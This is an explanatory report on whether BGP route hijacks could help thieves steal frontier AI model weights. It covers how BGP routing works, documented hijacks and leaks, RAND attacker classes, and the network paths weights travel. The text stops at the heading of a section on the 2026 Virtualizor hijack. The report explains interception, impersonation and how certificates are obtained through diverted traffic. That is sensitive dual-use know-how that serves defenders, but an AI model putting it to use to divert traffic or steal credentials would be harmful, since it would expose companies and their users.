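# Routing attacks and the theft of frontier AI model weights

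## What are model weights, and how does the internet decide where traffic goes?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them, some supporting code and enough computing power can run the model. A routing attack tries to divert internet traffic by giving networks false information about where to send it. Routing attacks are relevant to weight theft when a company sends weights, or the passwords and keys that protect them, across a network whose traffic someone else can divert or tap. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, because a thief would get their abilities without the limits the developer placed on their use.

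### What a copy of the weights is worth

A language model produces text by turning words into lists of numbers, multiplying and adding them through dozens of layers, and computing a score for each possible next word. The weights, also called parameters, are the fixed numbers used in these calculations. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them in small steps, over a vast body of text, until the scores become useful.

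Much of the money spent making a model goes into producing these numbers. A 2024 study of weight security by the research organisation RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid paying for a training run, unlike someone who stole only the training data or the code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), similarly notes that whoever holds a weight file can run the model immediately, or train it further, without doing any research of their own.

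The thief still needs the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and hardware to run the model on. RAND regards the architecture as harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees have to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to memorise. An attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is tiny compared with the cost of training, but running a very large model can take a lot of hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends linking 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its very large model Kimi K3. Few individuals own that much equipment, but a large company or a government could get it.

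Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can close a customer's account or refuse a request, because every request passes through its servers. A thief who runs the weights on private hardware never contacts those servers, and deleting one copy leaves any others intact. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, as already "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

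Weights are bulky, though, and two figures are enough to work out how bulky:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because its size is public. Moonshot AI put the weights online for anyone to download on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The developer's announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit number format. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 11.2 trillion bits, which is 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

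The real file is probably a little larger. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, the user hudabey's page for a converted version of the model, lists 2.72 trillion of the parameters as using the 4-bit format. The remaining 80 billion or so may use another format, and if they took 16 bits each, the total would be about 1.5 terabytes. File size depends on precision as much as on parameter count, so the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits throughout. Outsiders mostly have to guess the size of closed models. RAND, relying on an outside estimate for GPT-4, assumed that frontier weights take up terabytes and considered this an advantage for defenders, since the theft of so much data is easier to notice or stop.

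### How networks choose a route

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. A network with its own routing policy is called an autonomous system (AS) and has its own number. Carriers, cloud providers and hosting companies usually run at least one AS. With no central authority to supply routes, each AS uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the information on.

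A BGP announcement names a block of addresses, called a prefix, and lists the autonomous systems that traffic would cross to get there. The last system on the list is the origin, the network that holds the addresses. A number after a slash gives the size of the block, and a larger number means a smaller, more specific block. Addresses in IPv4, the older and still very common format, are 32 bits long. A /24 fixes the first 24 bits and leaves 8 free, which makes 256 addresses, while a /16 leaves 16 bits free and covers 65,536.

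When a router has two routes that cover a destination, it uses the more specific one. This lets a company take a small block of addresses from its carrier's larger block and connect it to the internet somewhere else. The specific route overrides the general one for those addresses only. But the rule also lets a false route override a genuine one if the false route is more specific.

Suppose an AI company keeps a storage server at 203.0.113.10. (The addresses and network numbers in this example are reserved for documentation.) The company's network, AS 64500, announces the prefix 203.0.113.0/24, and routers around the world learn that route. Then AS 64510, which has no right to the addresses, announces 203.0.113.0/25, the lower half of the same block. Every router that accepts the new announcement now has two routes to 203.0.113.10, picks the /25 and sends the traffic to AS 64510. Traffic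 for 203.0.113.200, in the upper half, still goes to the company. The company's machines are unchanged, and its own announcement is still in place.

If AS 64510 had announced the same /24 instead, routers would have chosen between the routes using other criteria, such as business preference and path length, and probably only part of the internet would have followed the false route. A real case would involve larger blocks than this example, because most networks ignore announcements for blocks smaller than a /24.

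BGP itself cannot check whether AS 64510 has a right to the block, although many operators now filter announcements against public records of which networks may originate which addresses. In *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, Doug Madory (2023) of the network-monitoring company Kentik divides false routes into two kinds. In a mis-origination, a network announces itself as the origin of addresses it does not control, as in the example above. In a path error, the origin is correct, but a network has inserted itself into a path where it does not belong. The two need different defences because checking the origin alone cannot detect a wrong path.

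Engineers also distinguish hijacks from leaks. A BGP hijack is an unauthorised announcement that draws another network's traffic, and the word usually implies intent. In a route leak, a network passes a genuine route on to others that should not receive it, usually by mistake. Madory warns that the distinction is often unclear because some incidents have both deliberate and accidental parts, the intent behind others remains unknown, and experts disagree about which word to use.

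### What a diverted route gives an attacker

For an attacker who wants weights, the gain from diverting traffic varies widely depending on what happens to the traffic next.

Often the traffic goes nowhere, causing an outage. In 2008, an attempt to block YouTube inside Pakistan cut off the site for much of the world this way. An AI company can lose money and customers during an outage, but a thief gains nothing, because a transfer of weights that breaks off halfway fails and the sender has to try again.

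An attacker who forwards the traffic to its destination, or who taps a line without changing any route, can observe the traffic's pattern. Routers need to read the addresses on each packet to deliver it, so anyone on the path can read them too, and can count and time the packets even when encryption hides the contents. A thief could use this information for reconnaissance, but it would not include any of the weights. A flow of more than a terabyte between two data centres might suggest that a company had just moved a model, and roughly where to, but it might equally be a backup or a batch of training data.

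In an interception, the attacker reads or copies the traffic, which still reaches its destination. This is harder to arrange than an outage, because the attacker needs a working path onward to the real server, and harder for the victim to notice, because the connection keeps working. Researchers outlined how to do it with BGP in 2008, and Madory dates the first documented case to 2013. Interception could in principle capture a complete weight file, but only if the attacker stays on the path for the whole transfer. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, or 19 minutes at ten. If the traffic is encrypted, the attacker also needs the keys to read it.

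In an impersonation attack, the attacker poses as the intended server and answers the diverted traffic. A machine trying to upload weights would send them to the attacker, while one trying to download weights would send only its request and any password or access token included with it. Those credentials could still matter more than the diverted traffic, since they might give the attacker access to the server where the weights are stored. Madory describes a 2018 case in which thieves collected login details through a fake cryptocurrency site and then used them to empty users' wallets.

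### What a TLS certificate proves

The standard protection against impersonation is TLS, the protocol that encrypts a connection and authenticates the server. The server presents a certificate, which ties a domain name to a public key, and shows that it holds the matching private key. The certificate is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature web browsers and other software accept. A valid certificate proves only that the applicant passed a check of control over the domain when the authority issued it, and that the server now holds the matching key. It does not prove that the server belongs to the company the user has in mind, that its software is safe, or that the traffic took the expected route. A routing attack can also defeat the authority's check. In one approved method, as Madory explains, the authority contacts the domain over an unencrypted connection and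 looks for content that it told the applicant to place there. It cannot require an authenticated connection because the applicant may be asking for its first certificate. An attacker who diverts this check can therefore obtain a valid certificate for someone else's domain, as happened in a 2022 theft from users of the cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap. If a certificate is not valid, the software should end the connection or at least warn the user, but many users clicked past the warning that the fake site of 2018 set off.

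### Attacker classes and security levels

How much of this an attacker can do depends on resources. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind them. Each class includes the abilities of the ones below it. A class describes a single operation, so the same intelligence agency may run one operation at OC4 and another at OC5. For every class there is a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection that a system needs in order to withstand it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who call the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, reprint the definitions of the classes, in essence as follows:

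- **OC1, amateur attempts (SL1):** one person with limited security expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- **OC2, professional opportunistic efforts (SL2):** one broadly capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000, with some attack infrastructure of their own.
- **OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders (SL3):** ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. The class also covers employees with far fewer resources but real access to the company's systems.
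- **OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (SL4):** 100 people with varied skills, a year and up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communication infrastructure.
- **OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (SL5):** 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades.

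The security levels offer weaker assurance at the top. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, whereas a system at SL5 is one that someone could plausibly claim stops most OC5 operations. The scale also rests on judgment. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about what the three lower classes can do than about the two upper ones, and their views varied widely on the group of methods that includes eavesdropping and wiretaps. That uncertainty matters for network attacks because OC4 is the lowest class whose definition mentions intercepting communication infrastructure. Route hijacks, however, may not require state backing, since thieves after cryptocurrency have carried out several and Madory reports no sign of a state behind them.

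## When do frontier weights travel over a network?

A developer has to move weights to train a model, back it up and serve it to users. Most publicly documented transfers happen inside data centres or on fibre that a cloud provider controls, where a BGP hijack has little or no effect. The main exception may be copying a finished model from one company's network to another's, and developers have published very little about how they do that.

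Machines in one building communicate over the site's own cables. Traffic between a cloud provider's data centres usually runs over its backbone, a private long-distance fibre network that the provider owns or rents. A company can also rent a leased line, a private connection between two fixed points, such as its own data centre and a cloud provider's network. In each case the operator sets the route, so an outsider's BGP announcement normally doesn't affect it, but a hijack can divert traffic that crosses the public internet.

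| Movement of weights | Usual path | Could a BGP hijack divert it? |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a training cluster | Cables inside one site | No |
| Between sites during training | Private backbone | Very unlikely |
| To storage and backup in the same cloud | Inside one site, or private backbone | Very unlikely, unless the customer has set up a public route |
| From a developer to another company's cloud | Undisclosed | Yes, if the copy crosses the public internet |
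| Between a cloud provider's regions | Private backbone | Very unlikely |
| To a customer's own premises | Carried by hand in one reported case | Not if carried by hand |

### Training within and between data centres

A frontier model is too large for a single chip, so developers spread its weights over many chips and pass data between them throughout training. At Microsoft's Fairwater sites, a rack holds up to 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), and the network beyond the rack connects GPUs at 800 gigabits a second, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025). At that speed, 1.4 terabytes would pass in 14 seconds. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that each GPU works on a slice of the training data and shares its results with the others, and then they all update the model together. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* says that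 Google's fastest links between AI chips are separate from its other networks. A BGP hijack cannot reach this kind of traffic, so an attacker would have to get into the building or the machines.

Some training jobs now need more power and space than one site can offer. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, to work on a single job. Microsoft says OpenAI uses this network. Because the link runs over dedicated fibre, some new and some bought years ago for other purposes, a hijacker could not divert the traffic with a false routing announcement. However, someone with physical access to the cable could try to tap it far from either site.

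Microsoft does not say how much of the traffic between the sites is weights. The sites have to exchange the results of their calculations, which are used to adjust the weights but are not a working model on their own. Complete copies of the weights may also travel between the sites. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, some machines typically run the model while others update it, and those running it need fresh weights as training goes on. If a developer put the two groups of machines at different sites, weights would travel between them repeatedly, perhaps for weeks.

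### Storage and backup within one cloud

During training, the machines also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the extra data needed to restart after a failure. A developer may keep these on site or back them up in another region (a group of data centres in one area).

The largest cloud providers say that traffic between their regions stays on their own networks. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers link private networks in different regions, and according to AWS's *What is VPC peering?* this traffic "never traverses the public internet". Microsoft says the same of all traffic between its data centres, including traffic to storage. Google Cloud tells customers that traffic on its backbone no longer crosses the public internet.

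A transfer within a cloud provider can stay on its private network even if the storage server has a public address. According to AWS's *Amazon VPC FAQs*, machines in AWS that use public addresses to reach each other communicate over the company's private network, unless the traffic goes to or from its regions in China. A hijacker who announced those addresses might draw in traffic from the rest of the internet, but AWS's routers would have an internal route to them. To divert a transfer between two AWS machines, the false route would have to get past the provider's filters and displace the genuine route inside its network. Private addresses are safer still, because networks do not announce them on the public internet.

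Customers can choose settings that weaken this protection. Google warns that connections to virtual machines through external addresses leave its network, and that customers must arrange encryption for these connections themselves. Microsoft's *Routing preference overview* describes an option that sends traffic between some of its storage services and outside users over the public internet for more of the journey. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer handles weights in either way. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

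Private fibre still runs long distances outside the provider's buildings. Microsoft's global network spans more than 165,000 miles, including undersea cables, and in one example the company gives, a request travels from London to Tokyo through France and across Arabia. Owning the cable makes it hard for outsiders to reroute the traffic but does not prevent tapping, as leaked documents about Google's and Yahoo's private links showed in 2013. AWS now encrypts all data sent over its network between sites before the data leaves the building.

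### Copies for cloud partners

A company may sell access to a model through several clouds. In February 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and its own service. It also offered Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in two AWS clouds for secret and top secret material. Users of those clouds need a security clearance and must work from accredited networks. The list shows where customers can use each model, but not whether each company named holds its own copy of the weights.

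More is public about Bedrock. AWS runs each developer's models in a separate deployment account that the developer cannot access, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, a page on the company's question-and-answer site, AWS re:Post. Developers upload their models to an escrow account, which a Bedrock account can then call, according to an older passage of AWS documentation quoted in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*. Each model therefore needs at least one upload. AWS can presumably distribute it to other regions over its backbone, much as it lets customers copy some customised models between regions, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*.

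If the developer already keeps the model in AWS, the upload may never leave Amazon's network. If the model is in another provider's data centre, the upload has to pass between companies. The developer could use a leased line, which AWS sells at 10 gigabits a second and Microsoft at up to 100. If it used a virtual private network (VPN) instead, which is an encrypted tunnel over the public internet, a BGP hijack could divert or interrupt the transfer.

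Cost is unlikely to rule out the private option for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars or more on a training run. At the prices in AWS re:Post's *How do I choose between VPC Peering, Transit Gateway, and Direct Connect*, a dedicated 10-gigabit port costs about $1,643 a month, plus a fee for the physical connection. Sending 1.4 terabytes out of AWS at $0.02 a gigabyte would add $28.

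Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed what kind of connection it uses to copy weights between companies, how often it does so, or how many copies exist. Anthropic redacted some details of its weight security on public safety grounds. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot tell whether its weights ever cross the public internet.

Anthropic has been more open about who can authorise access. Under its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for time-limited access. Partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, including approval of access for model deployments. Anthropic designed this programme to stop most attackers without state backing, and treats sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers as out of scope.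 The security of a copy on its way to an authorised destination depends on the network path and the encryption, not on these approval rules.

### Delivery to a customer's own machines

A few customers run a frontier model on their own premises. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that three US nuclear weapons laboratories share. The journalist Keating (2026) reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed security and the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases (quoted in van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado,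 which had moved to a classified network earlier in the year.

A BGP hijack cannot affect weights carried by hand on a storage drive, although someone could still steal the drive or break into the machines at either end. Anthropic has suggested that it may eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. Developers would then need a controlled way to move each new model to the machines that serve the public.

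### How long a transfer takes

The size of the file and the speed of the line set the shortest possible transfer time:

time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ line speed in bits per second

A 1.4-terabyte file takes 1.4 trillion × 8 ÷ 10 billion, or 1,120 seconds, to send over a 10-gigabit line, which is the 19 minutes given earlier. At 100 gigabits a second it takes under two minutes. The 5.6-terabyte, 16-bit version would take about 75 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Real transfers take longer because they share lines with other traffic and rarely run at full speed.

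Short transfers are hard for a hijacker to catch. The real number of transfers is not public, but suppose a developer sent 20 of these 19-minute copies a year over the public internet. Weights would be in transit for just over six hours a year, and a one-hour hijack at a random time would have about a 1 in 640 chance of covering a complete transfer. Even 200 copies a year would raise the chance only to about 1 in 64. A hijacker who knew the schedule in advance would do much better. Otherwise, the hijacker could keep the false route in place until a transfer happened, but this would give the victim and outside monitors more time to notice.

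An attacker with a wiretap or a compromised carrier router does not have this problem, because they can leave the routes alone and wait for months. A short transfer then gives little protection if the attacker can record at the speed of the line. Picking out the right traffic may still be difficult. When AWS introduced links between regions in 2017, it said that encrypting all customers' traffic on them with the same key made the traffic look alike and gave extra protection to customers who sent data only occasionally.

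### User queries, logins and software updates

Customers' queries and a model's answers cross the public internet far more often than the weights do. A query usually starts on the internet and enters the provider's private network at an edge site. Microsoft connects to other networks at more than 175 such locations. A BGP hijack could divert the query before it reaches the provider's network. That might expose what the customer asked, but queries and answers do not contain the weights.

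Staff logins and software updates are more useful to a thief. Employees may log in to cloud systems from an office or home, and the company's machines may download updates and code libraries from other companies' servers. A captured login or an altered update could let an attacker into the systems that hold the weights, even if the weights have never left a private network. Logins also give an attacker many more chances, since Anthropic makes staff with privileged cloud access log in again every hour.

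Anthropic plans for threats including stolen credentials and compromised software libraries. Its hardware security keys work only with specific domains, which makes fake login pages less useful to attackers. Its staff devices run only pre-approved software. It also rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

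## What have BGP hijacks and leaks done to the traffic they diverted?

The best-documented BGP hijacks and leaks have caused outages, sent traffic on long detours and helped thieves steal cryptocurrency. There is no public evidence that anyone obtained a large confidential file, such as a set of model weights, in any of the cases below. These cases cover a wide range of outcomes, but they aren't a representative sample because people mostly investigate incidents that broke something or cost someone money.

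| Case | Duration | Spread | Hijacker's gain | How people noticed | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2008 | 2 hours 14 minutes | Worldwide within two minutes | None | YouTube went down | Yes within Pakistan, but not worldwide |
| Belarus and Iceland, 2013 | At least 38 diversions, from minutes to days | Limited, at least in the Icelandic cases | A chance to copy traffic | A monitoring company sent test packets | Probably, but disputed |
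| Amazon's DNS addresses, 2018 | Not stated | Not stated | Logins and cryptocurrency | Users saw a certificate warning | Yes |
| Celer Bridge, 2022 | Not stated | Not stated | Cryptocurrency | Not stated | Yes |
| LACNIC's addresses, 2025 | 20, 15 and 5 minutes | Unclear | Unknown | Email went missing | Investigators think so |
| Bitcoin mining, 2026 | 24 episodes, from 90 seconds to 3 hours | Up to 1,600 mining sites at once | Under $17,000 | Miners' logs and dashboards looked wrong | Yes |

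The attackers who clearly profited did so by impersonating a server or redirecting payments, and they needed very little data. No one has been shown to have gained from the cases that exposed the most traffic.

### The YouTube outage

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced a /24 that contained the addresses of YouTube's website. According to Madory, it meant to discard YouTube traffic from inside Pakistan, but it also passed the route to its international carriers. One of them, PCCW Global, sent it on to the rest of the internet. YouTube was announcing the same addresses as part of a /22, a block four times as large, so routers preferred the false route.

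*YouTube Hijacking*, a study by RIPE NCC, Europe's internet address registry, reconstructs the timing from route collectors, which record the BGP announcements they receive from participating networks. The false route appeared at 18:47 UTC and reached its widest spread in the collectors' data within two minutes, but YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. It first announced the same /24, which recovered some of the traffic, and 11 minutes later it added two /25s. Any router that accepted the /25s would have sent its traffic to YouTube, but few networks passed them on. PCCW withdrew the false route at 21:01.

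Karrenberg (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack*, wrote that youtube.com became unreachable from "most, if not all, of the Internet". The study itself makes a more cautious claim about the number of sites affected, because the collectors record BGP announcements rather than traffic.

### Detours through Belarus and Iceland

In 2013, the monitoring company Renesys found that traffic was passing through Belarus or Iceland before continuing to its destination. *Someone’s Been Siphoning Data Through a Huge Security Hole in the Internet* (Zetter, 2013) reports at least 38 of these diversions, affecting about 1,500 address blocks. Traffic from New York to Los Angeles went to Moscow and Belarus, then back through New York. Later that year, traffic between two places in Denver went through Iceland. The targets included a large bank, the foreign ministries of several countries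 and a US internet telephone company.

Whoever controlled the detour could have copied any unencrypted data that passed through it, though no one has shown that this happened. The diversions captured only traffic going to the targeted addresses, not the replies.

Madory, then an analyst at Renesys, argued that the diversions were intentional. He thought some of the targets looked hand-picked, and he could see someone adjusting the announcements over time until the traffic flowed onward correctly. Síminn, the Icelandic carrier whose customers seemed to be the source of the later false routes, blamed a software malfunction in its Montreal equipment but did not reply when Renesys asked for details. Morrow (2013) offered another innocent explanation in *The New Threat*, a post to a network operators' mailing list. He thought the Icelandic routes looked like a leak from a route optimiser, a device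 that creates small, specific routes to steer a network's own traffic.

Morrow's explanation may fit Iceland, but it doesn't account for the Belarusian diversions. York (2014) recounts in *BGP Hijacking In Iceland And Belarus Shows Increased Need for BGP Security* that these happened almost daily in February 2013 and that the victims kept changing. Madory links the two groups of diversions mainly because the last Belarusian one and the first Icelandic one happened within minutes of each other. Even if he is right, the culprit remains unknown, since an outsider could have taken over the networks involved.

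A leak can expose traffic for much longer than any of these hijacks did. According to Madory, China Telecom for more than two years passed on routes from Verizon's Asia-Pacific network that it should not have shared, so some traffic bound for that network from around the world crossed mainland China. A related leak in 2017 sent some domestic US traffic through mainland China for ten days. Madory reports no evidence that anyone inspected the traffic.

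### Thefts of cryptocurrency

In 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's Domain Name System (DNS) servers, which translate domain names into network addresses. When users looked up the cryptocurrency site MyEtherWallet, the attackers supplied the address of the fake site described earlier. Madory estimates that they stole $17 million. His account describes no break-in at either company.

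The 2022 theft from Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service hosted on AWS, also involved Amazon's addresses. The attackers placed false entries in AltDB, a public routing database, which misled a carrier into believing that a small British hosting company was allowed to carry traffic for the addresses. Their announcements named an Amazon network as the origin, so checking the origin alone would not have revealed the hijack. The attackers then redirected users' funds to their own account.

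Hosting a service with a large cloud provider did not protect its users from these attacks because the users' connections, unlike transfers between AWS machines, crossed the public internet.

The most recent thefts took place in November 2026. Bitcoin miners usually join a pool, which assigns work to their machines and shares out the rewards. Many connect using Stratum V1, a protocol that sends everything unencrypted and gives a miner no way to check that it has reached the real pool. Attackers diverted these connections and posed as the pool, according to *SECURITY ALERT*, published by the pool operator Braiins. Braiins lists 24 episodes between 7 and 20 November, first in Latin America and then mostly in Europe. Those on 20 November lasted from 6 to 49 minutes, and each affected at least 1,050 mining sites.

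Bitcoin mining machines whose traffic was diverted kept running at full speed, but an attacker's account at another pool got the credit for their work, according to Whale Alert's *Forged internet routes hijacked Bitcoin mining traffic* (2026). Miners noticed that the real pool's dashboard showed them doing no work. Their logs also contained difficulty settings (which control how hard each piece of work is) far higher than any the real pool had sent. Despite its reach, the campaign diverted less than $17,000 in rewards, according to EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026).

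An attacker had already exploited this weakness in 2014. Virus Bulletin's *$83k in bitcoins 'stolen' through BGP hijack* (2014) reports that someone who worked for a Canadian internet provider, or had access to its networks, diverted miners' traffic bound for hosting companies including Amazon. Stratum V2, which encrypts the connection and authenticates the pool, would have prevented the 2026 thefts, as would TLS on machines that check the pool's certificate, but much of the industry had adopted neither.

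### A carrier deceived by forged documents

In the hijack of July 2025, an attacker posed as a small internet provider, using forged documents and a domain name similar to the real company's, and persuaded a multinational carrier to accept its routes. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes the investigation by APNIC and LACNIC, the address registries for the Asia-Pacific and for Latin America and the Caribbean.

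The attacker announced part of LACNIC's own address space for about 20 minutes on 9 July, 15 minutes the next day and five minutes on 12 July. The first clue was a report from a user whose email was not arriving. It came late in the evening and looked like a routine fault, so staff left it until the next day. Investigators at first suspected the small provider, but it turned out to be a victim too. The carrier then cut off the attacker's connection.

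APNIC concludes that the hijack was deliberate, partly because the same network number had appeared in similar events involving addresses from four regional registries. It interprets the short, irregular bursts as reconnaissance to test how far suspicious routes would spread. It is unclear how far they did spread, because APNIC writes both that the announcements reached "a small part of the Internet" and that the hijacks "propagated widely".

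What the attacker gained is also unclear. Investigators identified a web server and an email server among the attacker's machines, but APNIC does not report whether the email server received any of the missing messages. If it did, the attacker may have obtained some confidential data, though probably not much in 40 minutes.

### How often hijacks and leaks happen

Curator, a network security company, counted 11 global route leaks and one global hijack in the third quarter of 2026 and called the total abnormally high, according to ComNews' *CURATOR зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). The same team counted four global leaks and one hijack in the third quarter of 2025, according to Qrator Labs' *Q3 2025 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview*.

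To count as global, an incident must affect enough address blocks and networks and spread widely enough. The team also counts every network that appears to cause a hijack or leak of any size. The earlier figures in the table come from Qrator Labs' *2025 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026), *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026) and *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026).

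| Period | Global hijacks | Global leaks | Hijacking networks per month | Leaking networks per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 33 | 10,412 | 1,977 |
| 2025 | 5 | 25 | 8,587 | 1,966 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1 | 7 | 7,619 | 1,913 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0 | 7 | 6,047 | 1,996 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1 | 11 | Down 38.2% on the year | Down 6.4% on the year |

Global leaks in the first nine months of 2026 equalled the total for all of 2025. The number of networks involved in hijacks has fallen a long way since November 2021, when it reached 17,798, the founder of Qrator Labs told the news agency Trend. Curator credits the recent fall to the spread of ROAs, signed records of which network may originate a prefix. ROAs do not protect against route leaks.

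Most of these "hijacks" are probably not attacks. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) lists 79,257 networks in the global routing table on 5 September 2026. If 6,047 of them caused a hijack in a typical month, that is about one in 13, and it's hard to believe that so many were trying to steal traffic. Some hijacks may result from a mistyped address. Zetter notes that security companies also announce their customers' addresses to filter out floods of junk traffic. Systems that count hijacks can detect that an unexpected network has announced a block of addresses, but they usually can't determine why.

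The counts are also a poor measure of harm. A network that makes one typing error counts the same as one that carries out a theft, and a counted network may itself be a victim, like the small provider in 2025. The global figures are more likely to include large incidents, so they can include a harmless mistake and leave out a narrow, well-planned theft. Curator's third-quarter release describes the August 2026 hijack that delivered a malicious update to some users of the Virtualizor software, but doesn't indicate whether it was the quarter's one global hijack. If most of the hijacks are accidents, the number of deliberate attacks could rise while the total falls.

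### What the cases suggest about weights

The 2013 diversions are the closest precedent for stealing weights this way, because the traffic kept flowing while an outsider had the chance to copy it. They show that a hijacker can maintain a working detour, sometimes for days, but they are not evidence that anyone captured a large file or read encrypted data.

The 2018 theft better shows how a hijack might help a thief. The attackers needed only users' login details, which a hijacker can collect by diverting traffic for a few minutes. The KLAYswap attackers obtained a valid certificate and needed only to replace one code file. Madory estimates that they took $2 million over several hours. A hijack could likewise expose an AI company's logins and software downloads.

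Capturing the weights themselves would be harder, because a hijacker would need the right timing and, for encrypted data, the keys. Some hijacks do last long enough. The first burst in July 2025 lasted about as long as the 19-minute transfer in the earlier example, YouTube took 80 minutes to respond in 2008, and the longest mining episode lasted three hours.

The hijacker's network must also be able to handle the traffic it attracts. In 1997, a faulty router in the network AS7007 announced routes to a large share of the internet's addresses, and the resulting traffic overwhelmed that network. A single transfer of weights would be far smaller, but if the hijacker's network dropped part of it, the hijacker would not get a complete copy or pass all of the traffic on to its destination.

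Cryptocurrency thieves may also be a poor guide to how someone stealing weights would behave. They want money quickly and may not mind if victims notice the loss afterwards. A government seeking a rival's model would have more reason to stay hidden and could wait longer. No theft of weights by hijack is known, which is some evidence that the method is difficult or unattractive, but that evidence is weaker if such a theft could have gone unnoticed.

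### What route collectors would miss

A false route that spreads widely is hard to hide, because collectors around the world record it and researchers can study the records years later. Renesys once described BGP hijacking as highly conspicuous. A widespread hijack of an AI company's addresses would probably leave a public trace, even if nobody recognised it at the time.

A route that reaches only a few networks may leave no such trace. *YouTube Hijacking (February 24th 2008) Analysis of BGP Routing Dynamics* (Antony, Karrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used collectors with about 300 vantage points, and in 2013 Renesys was monitoring from more than 400 networks. Both are small samples of the internet. Tony Kapela, one of the two researchers who had demonstrated BGP interception in 2008, told Zetter that Renesys could miss a narrow hijack. In one of his demonstrations, the false announcements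 reached only the networks he meant to affect. He questioned whether the 2013 diversions were the first of their kind or just the first that anyone had seen.

Even when collectors record a false route, they can't show what happened to the traffic. The routing tables from 2013 suggested that the diverted traffic should have stopped in Belarus. Renesys was also sending about 250 million traceroutes a day, which are test packets that reveal the path traffic takes, and these showed that the traffic continued past Belarus. A traceroute can show that traffic went through a particular network, but not whether anyone there copied it.

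Most of the other cases came to light because something stopped working. YouTube went down, email went missing and miners' dashboards dropped to zero. A successful interception of weights might cause none of these symptoms, and if the detour was short enough, the extra delay might also go unnoticed. The purpose of a diversion can also stay hidden for years. In August 2013 the spyware company Hacking Team carried out hijacks over six days for an Italian police unit, and this became public through documents leaked from the company.

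Route collectors cannot detect a wiretap or a compromised router that copies traffic without changing its path, because neither requires a false route announcement.

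## How did the 2026 Virtualizor hijack obtain a valid certificate?

The certificate authority Let's Encrypt sent requests over the internet to check whether the applicant controlled Virtualizor's domain names. The attacker used a false route to divert these requests to their own server, which gave the correct answers, so Let's Encrypt issued the certificate. The attacker then posed as Virtualizor's update server and delivered malicious software to a small number of customers' machines.

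Hosting companies use Virtualizor to manage the virtual machines, or simulated computers, they rent out. Many virtual machines share one physical machine, called a host. Softaculous, which makes Virtualizor, kept its update server and customer billing site at the German hosting company Hetzner.

### Two waves in 33 hours

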